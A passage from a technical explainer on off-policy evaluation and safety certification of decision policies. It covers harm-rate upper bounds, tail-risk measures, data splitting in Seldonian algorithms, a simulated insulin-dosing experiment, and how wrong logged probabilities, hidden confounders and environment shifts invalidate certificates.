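The analyst computes an ordinary upper bound on the logged harm rate and multiplies it by b to get the *scaled bound*. If n independent trajectories contain no harm, the exact 95% upper bound h on the logged rate solves (1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05, so h is roughly 3/n and the scaled bound is roughly 3b/n.

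In the one-decision example, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If 10,000 harm-free records divide evenly between the actions, the complement bound is about

1.645 × 0.8 / √10,000 = 1.3%,

using the normal approximation, or 2.3% with the empirical Bernstein inequality. The scaled bound is 1.8 × 0.03% = 0.054%. Running the evaluation policy itself 10,000 times without harm would give 0.03%.

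*Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) instead applies the empirical Bernstein inequality directly to the weighted harms. The inequality's last term depends on the largest possible weight and keeps the bound above zero when the logs contain no harm. Like the scaled bound, this method needs full support and a known limit on the weights. The table compares all of these methods at 95% confidence on logs without any harm. The 0.9 and 0.6 policies are the two compared earlier, which pick action 1 with those probabilities.

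| Method | One decision, 0.9 policy, 10,000 logs | 20 decisions, 0.6 policy, 100,000 logs | 20 decisions, 0.9 policy, 100,000 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test on weighted harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complement bound | 1.3% | 0.57% | about 70% |
| Bernstein bound on weighted harm | 0.15% | 0.33% | over 100% |
| Scaled bound | 0.054% | 0.11% | over 100% |
| Running the evaluation policy | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.003% |

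(The complement bound's 70% comes from the truncated inequality, because the normal approximation is unreliable with such weights. Its other two entries use the normal approximation.)

In the last column, the largest weight is about 127,500, so the scaled bound is 382%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. Lowering the bound to 1% would require about 38 million harm-free trajectories. The complement bound on harm is 70%, but no hospital would accept a policy on the basis of a bound that high.

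The scaled bound does best in the first two columns because the logs contain no harm. When harms do occur, it gives each one the largest possible weight. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 one-decision records contain harm, all after action 2, which the evaluation policy rarely takes. The weighted estimate of that policy's harm rate is 0.2%, while the scaled bound is 2.1%, the complement bound 1.5% and the Bernstein bound 0.41%. The analyst should choose which bound to use before looking at the outcomes.

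The complement bound can also be too low by chance. If a log contains action 1 more often than expected, the average weight exceeds 1, and in about one harm-free log in twenty this makes the one-decision bound negative. That is within the 5% error rate, but a negative bound is not evidence that harm is impossible.

For single decisions with known probabilities, the analyst can allow for missing support without weighting the harmless outcomes. In each logged state, the analyst adds up the probabilities that the evaluation policy gives to actions the behaviour policy never takes. The average of these sums, plus a small allowance for chance, is an upper bound on the harm from unlogged actions. Adding it to the Bernstein bound raises that bound by 2 percentage points in the missing-support example. The method is harder to apply to longer trajectories, because the analyst also has to estimate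 how often the evaluation policy would reach each later state.

### What it costs to count harmless outcomes

The gap between 1.3% and 0.15% in the table comes from variance. When harm is rare, nearly every record contributes its weight to the complement bound, so the estimate includes nearly all the variation in the weights. Only the few harmful records contribute to a direct estimate of harm, so it varies less.

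Bourigault and Bourigault measured this cost. Their setting is a system that sends each request to one of several language models, and "harm" means that a request exceeds its budget. Each candidate policy always takes one particular action, which the logs contain once in W requests, so its weights are either W or 0. Let u be the harm rate that the operator will tolerate and p = 1 − u. For a candidate near that limit, the weighted harms have a variance of about Wu and the weighted harmless outcomes a variance of about Wp. To certify a policy whose harm rate is γ below the limit, an analyst needs records in proportion to

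Wu / γ² when weighting harms, or Wp / γ² when weighting harmless outcomes.

The ratio between the two expressions is p/(1 − p), which is 99 for a 1% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit. With W = 10, u = 1% and γ = 0.5%, the expressions equal 4,000 and 396,000. These figures leave out constants and a factor that depends on the confidence level and the number of candidates.

Bourigault and Bourigault also prove that, for this family of problems, no analysis that uses only the weighted harmless outcomes can avoid the penalty. Those values are zero after any harm, whichever action caused it. They illustrate this with two logs of four requests each. Both logs contain one harmless use of each of two actions, but action 1 caused both harms in one log and action 2 caused both in the other. The weighted harmless outcomes are identical, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two logs.

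An operator can avoid this loss by storing the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares for each candidate. Subtracting the harmless totals from these gives the harmful totals without new data. The weighted rates of harmful and harmless outcomes add up to the average weight, which is rarely exactly 1, so subtracting the harmless rate from 1 usually doesn't give the harmful rate.

In 2,000 simulations at each log size, the amount of data needed for a 90% chance of certifying a safe candidate grew as 1/u² when the test used only harmless outcomes, and roughly as 1/u when it also used the action counts. On RouterBench, a collection of recorded language-model answers, adding the action counts changed which policy the researchers could certify from a log of the same size.

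The saving in data depends on the assumption of full support. The complement bound needs more data because it counts unlogged behaviour as harmful. Where support is doubtful, a hospital that doesn't use this bound may be relying on the 0.098% from the first example.

### Why a good average can hide bad outcomes

A bound on expected return only loosely constrains the worst runs. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the average is at least 0.9, up to 10% of runs could still have a return of zero. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* that policies with similar average returns can differ sharply in their rare failures.

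Two measures describe the bad end of the distribution. The α-*quantile*, or value at risk, is the smallest return r for which at least a share α of runs score r or less. The *conditional value at risk*, CVaR, is the average return over the worst share α of runs. If 950 of 1,000 patients have a return of 0.8, 40 have 0.5 and 10 have 0, the average is 0.78, the 5% quantile is 0.5 and the 5% CVaR is 0.4. If the ten worst patients improved from 0 to 0.4, the 5% quantile would not change, but the CVaR would rise to 0.48.

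Neither measure shows whether the new policy made particular people worse off. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses "harm rate" for the probability that a person does worse under the new policy than under the baseline. If a treatment raises the recovery rate from 50% to 70%, it may have harmed nobody, or it may have prevented recovery in as many as 30% of patients while curing another 50%. Ordinary outcome records can't distinguish these cases because they show each patient under only one treatment. The upper bounds in this section limit how often harmful outcomes occur under the new policy, whether or not the policy caused them.

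### Estimating the whole distribution

Multiplying returns by importance weights corrects their average but not their quantiles. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply the weights to counts instead. For any level v, their estimate of the probability that the evaluation policy's return is at most v is

F̂(v) = (1/n) × Σ w_i × 1{R_i ≤ v},

where 1{R_i ≤ v} is 1 if the return is at most v and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased at every v under the support condition, and it converges to the true distribution as data accumulate. From F̂ the analyst can compute a quantile, a CVaR, a variance or any other property, although those estimates may be biased in finite samples.

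For guaranteed bounds, Chandak and colleagues choose several return levels and compute a confidence interval for the true probability F(v) at each, dividing δ among the intervals. Because F never decreases as v rises, intervals at a few levels are enough to enclose the whole curve in a band. The lowest value of the quantile or CVaR among the curves in the band is a valid lower bound, and the bounds on every property hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

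For example, suppose the only interval shows that at most 3% of runs have a return of 0.5 or less. In the worst distribution that fits, 3% of runs return 0 and the rest barely more than 0.5. The average is therefore at least 0.485, the 5% quantile at least 0.5, and the 5% CVaR at least

(0.03 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.5) / 0.05 = 0.2.

All three results depend on the 3%, an upper bound on the probability of a bad outcome, so every warning about harm applies to it. If a log of the disastrous treatment contains no disasters, F̂(0) is zero and the estimated 5% quantile is 1, although 68% of the evaluation policy's runs return 0. An analyst can guard against this by finding a lower bound on the probability of a return above v and subtracting it from 1, as in the complement bound.

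A certificate for a quantile is also a harm certificate. As Bourigault and Bourigault note, "the 99th percentile of cost is within budget" means the same as "at most 1% of requests exceed the budget". The certificate limits how often requests exceed the budget but not by how much, so an operator who fears a few enormous losses would also need a bound on CVaR.

Chandak and colleagues tested their method on a diabetes simulator, a recommendation task and a gridworld with partly hidden states, with 30 trials each. Their bounds on the average were competitive with the truncated bound designed specifically for the average. Bounds on variance and CVaR needed more samples to narrow than bounds on the median did. Bootstrap versions were much tighter but had no guarantee.

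Iwaki and Osogami (2026), in *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that helps to explain why tails are hard. They study one step of estimating a return distribution from N records of the same state and action. Their error bound for a quantile is proportional to

1 / ( f × √N ),

where f is the density of returns at that quantile, meaning how closely the returns cluster there. In a bell-shaped distribution, the density at the 1% quantile is about a fifteenth of the density at the median, so the error bound is 15 times as wide. Matching the median's precision would take about 225 times as many records. An analyst with mismatched logs also has to pay the cost of the importance weights.

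When data on extreme losses are scarce, an evaluator can assume a shape for the tail of the loss distribution. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to losses above a high threshold and extrapolates to larger ones. The paper does this to train policies, but a certificate built the same way would also depend on the fitted shape holding for losses larger than any in the logs.

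### Sampling from a policy that fails more often

A mismatch can be an advantage if the analyst can choose a behaviour policy that fails often. The data then contain many failures, and importance weights scale their frequency back down to what it would be under the evaluation policy. This requires a setting where failures during data collection hurt nobody, such as a simulator or an isolated computer.

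*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a language model produces a chosen rare output. The method alters the model's parameters until that output becomes common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results to estimate the original model's probability of producing it. The paper tests the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in two fairly small models, and compares the results with independent estimates of the true probabilities. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as sampling the original model, with training included.

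With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error for such events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. Estimates with this much error are useful for telling a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but they are not upper confidence bounds.

The main danger is under-coverage, Yang and colleagues' term for when the altered model rarely fails in some of the ways the original can. Suppose a failure can happen in two ways, each with a probability of 5 in 100 million. The altered model produces one of them half the time and leaves the other as rare as before. In 1,000 samples, about 500 show the common failure, each with a weight of one in ten million, so the estimate is about 5 in 100 million, half the true total. The failures in the sample all have the same weight, so there is no sign in the data that the other kind is missing.

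## The safety test and the choice of which policy to test

The confidence bounds described so far assume that the choice of policy did not depend on the data used to test it. But an algorithm usually searches many policies and proposes the one that looks best in the logs. If the analyst then computes the bound from the same logs, δ no longer limits the probability of a false certificate.

### Why the best-looking policy needs fresh data

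Suppose a hospital divides its patients into 20 groups and has 50 records for each. Doctors chose each of two treatments with probability 0.5, and both treatments succeed in 60% of patients in every group. About a million rules (2^20) assign one treatment to each group, and each rule has a true value of 0.60.

A computer now searches for the rule with the highest importance sampling estimate. In each group it picks the treatment with more recorded successes, which may, by chance, have worked better in that sample or been used more often. On average, the winning rule has an estimated value of about 0.69, and a t-test on the same 1,000 records gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.64. If the hospital required a true value of 0.61, which no rule achieves, it would issue a false certificate about nine times in ten.

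If the computer instead used 200 of the records to choose a rule and tested it on the other 800, the probability of a false certificate would be about 2%. The chosen rule's estimate on the first 200 records would still be too high, but the luck that inflated it would not carry over to the other 800.

The error grows quickly even with a short list of policies. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests at δ = 0.05 on policies just below the threshold, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach

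1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Tests on the same log are not independent, so the figure could be lower than 64% or higher.

### Splitting the log

Thomas and colleagues built their method for high-confidence policy improvement around this problem. The user supplies the logs, a threshold c and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm follows four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
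2. Use only the training set to choose one candidate policy.
3. Compute a lower bound L on the candidate's expected return from the test set, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if L is at least c. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The test trajectories played no part in choosing the candidate, so the bound applies to it as it would to any fixed policy. The algorithm so returns an inadequate policy with probability at most δ, however badly the search in step 2 went. An analyst can use a biased model to choose the candidate, because the bias affects which policy is tested but not whether the test is valid.

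The two sets must be independent, which takes care when one person supplies several records. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes an advertising system that treats all of a user's visits as one trajectory and puts each user in only one of three data sets. The algorithm learns from the first set, uses off-policy estimates on the second to select the best policy found during training, and evaluates that policy on the third.

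The *Seldonian* framework of Thomas and colleagues extends the four steps to any measure of harm the user can estimate from data. The algorithm's designer must ensure, before any user supplies data, that the probability of returning an unacceptable solution is at most δ. A user can set several limits on harm at once, each with its own δ, without knowing which policies would break them. If the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", a hospital can keep its current policy.

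The guarantee is exact only if the bound in step 3 is exact. The later papers use the name *quasi-Seldonian* for the "semi-safe" algorithms, which rely on a t-test or the bootstrap. Thomas and colleagues often prefer these algorithms in practice because the exact versions tend to need too much data.

### The price of testing several policies

Setting aside a fifth of the trajectories to search for a policy leaves fewer for the safety test, which widens the margin a t-test allows for chance by about 12%. The search is also limited to that small training set.

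An analyst with a short list of policies can instead use all the data for each test and divide δ among the policies. For k policies, each test uses δ/k, so the chance of any false certificate is at most δ even if the tests are related. With 20 policies and δ = 0.05, each test runs at 0.0025. In a large sample, this makes the t-test's allowance 1.7 times as wide, which would take almost three times as much data to offset.

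In the hospital example, dividing δ among a million rules would increase the allowance from about 0.05 to 0.16, while splitting the records would increase it only to 0.055. Splitting is therefore much better for a large search, but dividing δ suits a handful of policies that experts have already proposed.

The analyst can also test several policies without dividing δ by putting them in order before seeing the test data. The analyst then tests each in turn at the full δ and stops at the first failure. A false certificate requires the first inadequate policy in the list to pass, which happens with probability at most δ. But a failure leaves every later policy untested, including good ones.

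### Testing again as data arrive

Most organisations will want to improve a policy more than once. Thomas and colleagues describe an algorithm called Daedalus that repeats the four steps. In each round, it runs the best policy approved so far, divides the new trajectories between the training and test sets, and tests a new candidate. After approving a policy, it empties the test set.

The limit δ applies to each round separately, so over k rounds the chance of at least one false certificate can be as high as kδ. (The paper prints 2δ for k rounds, which appears to be a misprint.) A user who wants a total of 5% over 20 rounds could use 0.25% in each. The user could also use half of δ in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on. This keeps the total below δ however many rounds there are, but the tests soon become very strict.

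Emptying the test set wastes data, so the experiments used a variant, Daedalus2, which keeps the old test trajectories and lets them influence the choice of later candidates. This breaks the independence that justified the split. Thomas and colleagues argue that the effect is small compared with how conservative the truncated bound is, and the low error rates in their mountain-car experiments support this. They also saw no errors in the advertising simulations, but ran only ten trials per method.

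Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, go further and reuse all the data in every round. Their algorithm, which learns to rank search results, updates the policy after each new record and computes a lower bound on the new policy's performance from the same log it used for the update. It deploys the new policy if that bound is at least as high as an upper bound on the current policy's performance.

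Jagerman and colleagues state that at any one time the algorithm deploys a worse policy with probability at most 2δ, or 10% in their experiments. Their proof doesn't establish this probability. It applies bounds for a fixed policy to one that depends on the data, and it covers only one round of an algorithm that runs a test after every record. Requiring the two bounds not to overlap does make errors less likely, and they report that the method was safe in experiments on text classification and document retrieval.

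### Why the search stays close to the behaviour policy

A candidate with a high estimated return is useless if it is certain to fail the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore use the training set to predict the bound that each policy would get from the m test trajectories. For the t-test, they compute the mean and variance V of the weighted returns in the training set, then apply the usual formula with m as the sample size. Among the policies with a predicted bound of at least c, the search picks the one with the highest estimated return. If there are none, it picks the policy with the highest predicted bound.

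The variance V grows with the mismatch, so this rule tends to exclude policies far from the behaviour policy. In the 20-decision example, the behaviour policy chooses action 1 half the time, and choosing it more often is always better. The table shows the average 95% t-test bound for candidate policies that choose it more often, calculated using the true variances.

| Probability of action 1 | True return | Bound from 800 test trajectories | Bound from 80,000 test trajectories |
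|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.594 | 0.599 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.577 | 0.616 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.470 | 0.623 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | −0.22 | 0.572 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | −5.1 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | −41 | −3.5 |

If the threshold is the current return of 0.60, no candidate in the table is likely to pass with 800 test trajectories. With 80,000, the search would select a policy that chooses action 1 about 77% of the time and has a true return of 0.654. The best policy always chooses action 1, but its bound would not reach 0.60 without about 140 million test trajectories.

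That 77% policy would also fail about half the time, because its average bound is right at the threshold. Thomas and colleagues avoid this in a later general-purpose algorithm by doubling the predicted allowance for chance during the search. Here, doubling it would lead to a policy that chooses action 1 about 71% of the time, which has a slightly lower return but passes roughly 95% of the time.

Small training sets make the prediction itself unreliable, since they may contain none of the large weights that dominate V. The search can then choose a policy that seems certain to pass and fails. To reduce this problem, Thomas and colleagues sometimes restrict the search to mixtures

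α × π(a | s) + (1 − α) × π₀(a | s),

where π₀ is the initial policy and cross-validation on the training set picks α. If π₀ gives an action probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the new probability must lie between 0.2 and 0.7. In mountain car, this reduced the data needed to approve an improvement with the truncated bound from 900 trajectories to 400.

This preference for nearby policies is arguably sensible caution, because the logs contain little evidence about distant ones. One objection is that large improvements have almost no chance of passing, so the method mostly approves small adjustments to current practice. The table supports this objection for long sequences of decisions, although the problem there comes from importance sampling rather than the split.

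The mountain-car results show that large improvements are sometimes possible, since all three kinds of bound led to an optimal policy with 5,000 trajectories. Smaller steps also help, because each approved policy generates data closer to the next candidate. With 200 trajectories and the approximate bounds, a single round reached an average return of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. The objection is stronger for a hospital that revises its dosing protocol every few years than for a website that can take many such steps in a month.

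### The insulin experiment

People with type 1 diabetes often calculate their insulin dose before a meal with the formula

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + meal size / CR,

where CF and CR are numbers that a doctor adjusts for each person. A CR that is too small causes overdoses and dangerously low blood sugar, or hypoglycaemia. Thomas and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could adjust the numbers without making hypoglycaemia more common.

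The experiment used one simulated adult, who ate three meals a day of random size at random times. Each day, the behaviour policy drew a new CR between 8.5 and 11 and a new CF between 10 and 15. The algorithm could replace this range with any of 27 smaller ones, each covering a quarter of it. It had to choose the one with the best overall blood sugar control, subject to the constraint that a graded measure of low blood sugar did not get worse (δ = 0.05).

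This design avoids most of the difficulty of long trajectories. One random draw decides the policy for the whole day, so each day has a single weight instead of a product of ratios. That weight is 4 if the day's numbers fall in the candidate range and 0 if they don't. With 180 days of data, about 45 are informative about any one candidate. The experimenters also reduced the variance by using a model of a different simulated patient as a baseline, as in doubly robust estimation. The best settings for that model would have caused frequent hypoglycaemia in the test patient, so letting the model choose the policy would have been dangerous.

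With only 27 candidates, the algorithm did not split the data. It ran 28 t-tests, one for each candidate and one for current practice, each at level δ/28. With 45 informative days, dividing δ this way makes the allowance about 1.8 times as wide as it would be for a single test. Splitting the data would have widened it by only about 12%, but would have left around nine informative days per candidate for choosing among them.

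The comparison algorithm used the same candidates and estimates but had no constraint. It always chose the range with the highest estimated return, using a reward that penalised low blood sugar as well as high. When data were scarce, the range it chose often made hypoglycaemia more common. By about 75 days, its failure rate had fallen to around 5% or less.

The constrained algorithm did not increase the measure of low blood sugar in any of the 200 trials. It sometimes returned a new policy after one month, frequently after 100 to 150 days, and almost always after six months. In the published version, Thomas and colleagues summarise the delay as one to five months of data. Without the borrowed patient model, the constrained algorithm sometimes returned a harmful policy, but in well under 5% of trials.

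The guarantee therefore required waiting a few weeks to a few months. By day 75 the unconstrained algorithm had become fairly safe too, so the guarantee was arguably unnecessary after that, but the experimenters knew this only because they could run each policy in the simulator, which a real patient's doctor could not do. The experiment is good evidence that the test works with a modest mismatch and one random choice per day, but much weaker evidence about policies that make 20 different random choices in a row.

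The doctor's initial range included CR values near 8.5, which caused frequent hypoglycaemia, and the comparison algorithm searched the same range, so the range does not explain why the results were safe.

### What a pass covers

A pass applies only to the exact policy tested. If engineers later retrain it or adjust its settings, the result is a new policy that needs its own test. Thomas and colleagues also point out that whether a policy counts as safe depends on what someone can conclude from the data, so the same policy can fail with one log and pass with a larger one.

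The environment must also stay the same. Theocharous and colleagues note that marketing data often break this assumption because trends and seasons keep changing customers' behaviour. Companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason. Daily retraining makes the logs less out of date, but it also means testing a new policy every day, and the error probabilities add up as they do in Daedalus.

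The guarantee covers only the harm that the user specified. In the insulin experiment, the constraint covered only low blood sugar, so a policy that let blood sugar run too high could still satisfy it. The overall reward discouraged high blood sugar but offered no guarantee against it. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

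### Certifying the training data

Some users can recognise a dangerous run but can't write down a measure of harm. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, address this case by certifying the data a policy learns from. Their method needs comparisons showing which short clips are safer, and a yes-or-no judgement of whether each of 200 logged trajectories exceeded a safety budget.

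A model learns from the comparisons to give each trajectory a safety score. The algorithm looks for a cut-off score above which at most 25% of the trajectories are unsafe, with δ = 0.1. It tries cut-offs in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first one that fails a test based on the 200 judgements. A new policy then learns to imitate the selected trajectories. If even the strictest cut-off fails, the algorithm reports that it has no certificate but still trains the policy on a conservative selection.

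Across 15 simulated tasks, the final policies stayed within the safety budget on 12, but the algorithm certified the data on only 4. Haroon and Fleming attribute this gap partly to the yes-or-no judgements, which count a cost of 26 as entirely unsafe when the budget is 25.

A certificate for the data does not guarantee a safe policy, because it does not cover the mismatch between the data and the policy trained on it. On a simulated swimming task, 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well within the 25% limit, but the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Imitation is never perfect, and small differences can take a policy into situations that the selected trajectories rarely include.

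Haroon and Fleming also measured how often the certificates were wrong by repeating the calibration 2,000 times in each setting, judging new trajectories each time. At most 7.8% of the attempts in any setting produced a false certificate, which is within the allowed 10%. On Ant, a task with a simulated four-legged robot, fewer than 1% of the attempts produced a certificate, but all of those certificates were false.

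They suggest reporting an estimate of how often the procedure would issue a certificate. Dividing δ by that rate gives an upper limit on the share of certificates that are false. With δ = 0.1, the limit is 20% if the procedure certifies half the time. If it certifies less than 10% of the time, the limit exceeds 100% and provides no reassurance. The same calculation applies to the split-data test.

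## When the logs misdescribe how the data arose

Every bound so far assumes that the log correctly describes how the data arose. If it doesn't, more data narrows the interval without moving it closer to the policy's true value. With enough data the interval excludes that value, and δ no longer limits the probability of a false certificate.

### Wrong action probabilities

An importance weight divides by the behaviour policy's probability at every step, so errors in that probability compound. If clinicians choose a treatment half the time but the logged probability is 0.4, each use of the treatment inflates the weight by a factor of 1.25, and after 20 uses in a row the weight is about 87 times too large.

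*Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) gives an upper bound on the resulting bias that grows exponentially with the horizon, and shows by example that the bias can grow that fast. In the example, the behaviour policy acts at random and the estimated probabilities are slightly too low along the path to one state.

Weighted importance sampling removes part of this error, but what remains is harder to notice. Take the treatment that is harmless up to 17 uses in 20 and disastrous beyond that. Clinicians gave it with probability 0.5, and the analyst believes the figure was 0.6. The single-step ratios are then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the weighted estimate converges to the value of a policy that gives the treatment with probability

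(0.5 × 1.5) / (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.857.

The evaluation policy gives it with probability 0.9. That small difference lowers the estimated disaster rate from 68% to 44%, and a larger log only makes the analyst more confident in the 44% estimate.

An analyst can allow for errors in the recorded probabilities if they know how large those errors can be. If no recorded probability is too low by more than a factor of k, and returns are never negative, the ordinary estimate is too high by at most a factor of k^T over T decisions. Dividing the lower bound by k^T therefore keeps it valid. Over 20 decisions, this correction lowers a bound of 0.60 to 0.49 for errors of 1%, and to 0.23 for errors of 5%. But estimating a probability near 0.5 to within 1% takes about 38,000 recorded decisions in each kind of state.

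### Estimating the probabilities from the log

Most hospital logs contain no probabilities, so these have to be estimated. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimated probabilities often give a smaller error than the true ones.

For a single decision, estimating the behaviour policy's probabilities from the same log gives Li and colleagues' regression estimator, which corrects for chance variation in the logged actions. Suppose a log of 1,000 records in the one-decision example contains 520 uses of action 1 and 480 of action 2, with success rates of exactly 70% and 50%. Weighting by the true probabilities gives an estimate of 0.703, while weighting by the observed frequencies gives the correct value of 0.68.

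Hanna and colleagues extended the idea to sequences. Across 100 trials in a gridworld, using estimated probabilities improved the ordinary, weighted and weighted doubly robust estimators. The advantage disappeared when they estimated the probabilities from a separate data set, because the action frequencies in one log don't reflect the chance variation in another.

In one experiment on a small problem with five decisions, the estimated behaviour policy could depend on earlier states and actions, although the true policy used only the current state. This greatly reduced the error in large samples and increased it in small ones. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) explains both effects. Estimating the probabilities works like adding a model of the rewards, which turns importance sampling into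 a form of doubly robust estimation. Conditioning on a longer history lowers the large-sample variance of ordinary and per-decision importance sampling but increases their bias in small samples. It does not reduce the variance of a doubly robust estimator whose value model is already correct, and it increases the variance of marginalised importance sampling.

A smaller error still doesn't produce a valid certificate. The exact bounds need independent weighted returns whose mean is at most J(π_e). Estimating the probabilities from the same log makes every weight depend on every trajectory and biases the estimate. Fitting them on a separate part of the log restores independence, but it loses the accuracy gain and doesn't correct errors in the probabilities. Hanna and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the right answer if the family of candidate behaviour policies contains the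 true one, but nobody can confirm that condition when the log records the decisions of a hospital's doctors. They also leave open how large the bias is in small samples.

Their experiments with simulated robots also show that the direction of the error can depend on how long the analyst trains the behaviour model. Early in training, the neural network gives the logged actions low probabilities, so the weights are large and the estimates are too high. Later, the estimates become too low. Stopping when the network best predicted held-out actions did not give the smallest estimation error. For a certificate of minimum return, undertraining the network is more dangerous than training it too long, because it leads to overestimates of the return.

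Feng and colleagues point out that there may be no single behaviour policy, because the data may come from a mixture of policies. Suppose half of a hospital's doctors choose action 1 nine times in ten and the other half one time in ten, and each patient sees one doctor for all 20 decisions. Action 1 then makes up half of the log. Suppose also that the evaluation policy chooses action 1 with probability 0.9. An analyst who uses 0.5 as the behaviour probability gives a trajectory with action 1 at all 20 decisions a weight of 127,500. But about 6% of patients have such a trajectory, and its correct weight is 2. The frequency of 0.5 is accurate, but the analyst multiplied it across decisions as if a patient's treatments were independent of each other. Estimating each probability conditional on the patient's earlier treatments would largely correct the error.

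### Hidden causes

Clinicians also act on things that nobody writes down, such as how a patient looks or what the patient says. If such a factor affects both the treatment and the outcome, it is a *hidden confounder*. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, give the example of undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics. Patients who receive antibiotics late may then do worse partly because of the heart failure itself.

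Jiang and Xie define the data for importance sampling as actions drawn from the behaviour policy given the *recorded* state. Under hidden confounding, the actions also depended on something unrecorded. The analyst can know exactly how often doctors treat patients with a given chart and still get the wrong answer, because treated and untreated patients with identical charts differ in ways the charts don't show. Learned value models and the intervals that need no behaviour probabilities have the same problem.

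Without a limit on how much hidden factors influence treatment, we can infer almost nothing about a new policy from the logs. Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that for two patients with the same recorded history but different hidden factors, the odds of one treatment over another differ by at most a factor Γ. If Γ is 1, the hidden factors have no influence. If Γ is 2 and one patient has an even chance of treatment, the other's chance lies between 33% and 67%.

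Even a modest Γ causes large errors when it applies at every decision. In an example from the paper, half of the patients have a hidden mild form of the disease and recover, the others don't, and treatment makes no difference. With Γ = 2, doctors give action 1 with probability 59% in mild cases and 41% in severe ones. The true value of always giving action 1 is 0.50. With unlimited data, off-policy evaluation estimates it at 0.59 for one decision, 0.85 for five, 0.97 for ten and 0.999 for twenty. The estimate rises because mild cases make up a growing share of the patients who receive action 1 every time.

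Namkoong and colleagues conclude that evaluation is nearly always unreliable in this situation, and turn to problems where the hidden factor affects only one decision. For example, a doctor may choose the first treatment partly on impressions, and the team then follows a protocol based on recorded measurements. For such problems, the simplest worst-case bound divides the weighted returns by Γ. In the one-decision example, with Γ = 2, this lowers the estimate from 0.68 to 0.34.

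That is too pessimistic, because a hidden factor cannot make every patient less likely to succeed than the recorded average. A tighter bound treats the two groups separately. Half of the patients received action 1, and 70% of them succeeded. The other half did not receive it, and their success rate under action 1 could have been as low as

0.7 / (0.7 + 2 × 0.3) = 0.54.

The worst case for action 1 is the average of 0.70 and 0.54, which is 0.62. The same calculation for action 2 gives 0.42. The policy's worst-case value is therefore 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.60, which equals the performance of current practice. So the conclusion that the new policy is better would hold for any Γ up to about 2, whereas the simple bound supports it only up to 1.13.

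The Γ at which a conclusion fails is called its *design sensitivity*. This is probably the most useful number to report, since nobody can measure the true Γ from the logs. Someone who knows the clinicians has to judge whether an influence of that size is plausible.

In one of the paper's simulations, children with autism receive either therapist-led language training or a speech device, and clinicians decide after 12 weeks who should switch to the device. When a hidden factor influenced that decision with strength Γ = 2, standard evaluation ranked the policy that allowed switching higher, although it was worse. The tighter bound with Γ = 2 showed that confounding could explain that policy's apparent advantage. In a second version, where allowing switching really was better, the bound supported it up to Γ = 4.2.

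These bounds still rely on importance weights for the other decisions, and Namkoong and colleagues report that beyond about ten decisions the policies overlapped too little. They prove only that the bound converges as data accumulate, so a certificate would need a further allowance for sampling error. Their method also doesn't solve the harder optimisation problem that arises when hidden factors influence even two to five decisions. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) extends this line of research from evaluating policies to learning them.

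### A changed environment

Importance weights correct for a change of policy but not for a change in how the environment responds to actions. Suppose that after logging ends, a change in the patient population lowers action 1's success rate from 0.70 to 0.60, which reduces the evaluation policy's value from 0.68 to 0.59. A million old records would still give a lower bound of about 0.679, so a hospital that required a value of at least 0.60 would falsely certify the policy with high confidence.

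If the change began during logging, the dates in the log can reveal it. Suppose action 1's success rate fell steadily from 0.80 to 0.60 over the year. The full log again gives an estimate of 0.68, but separate estimates for the four quarters are about 0.75, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.61, and a straight line through them predicts 0.57 for the next quarter. An analyst can build a bound around that forecast instead of the average, but each quarter has only a fourth of the data, and the bound is valid only if the trend continues. Using only the latest quarter is simpler, but its estimate of 0.61 is still too high in this case.

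Deployment can change the environment. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI treatment advice, points out that recommendations have an effect only if clinicians follow them. If clinicians follow some and override others, the hospital is running a mixture of the system's choices and their own. Overrides may also depend on unrecorded signs. This mixture could make care safer or less safe, but the certificate covers only the system's own policy, which the hospital isn't running.

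### A single bad record

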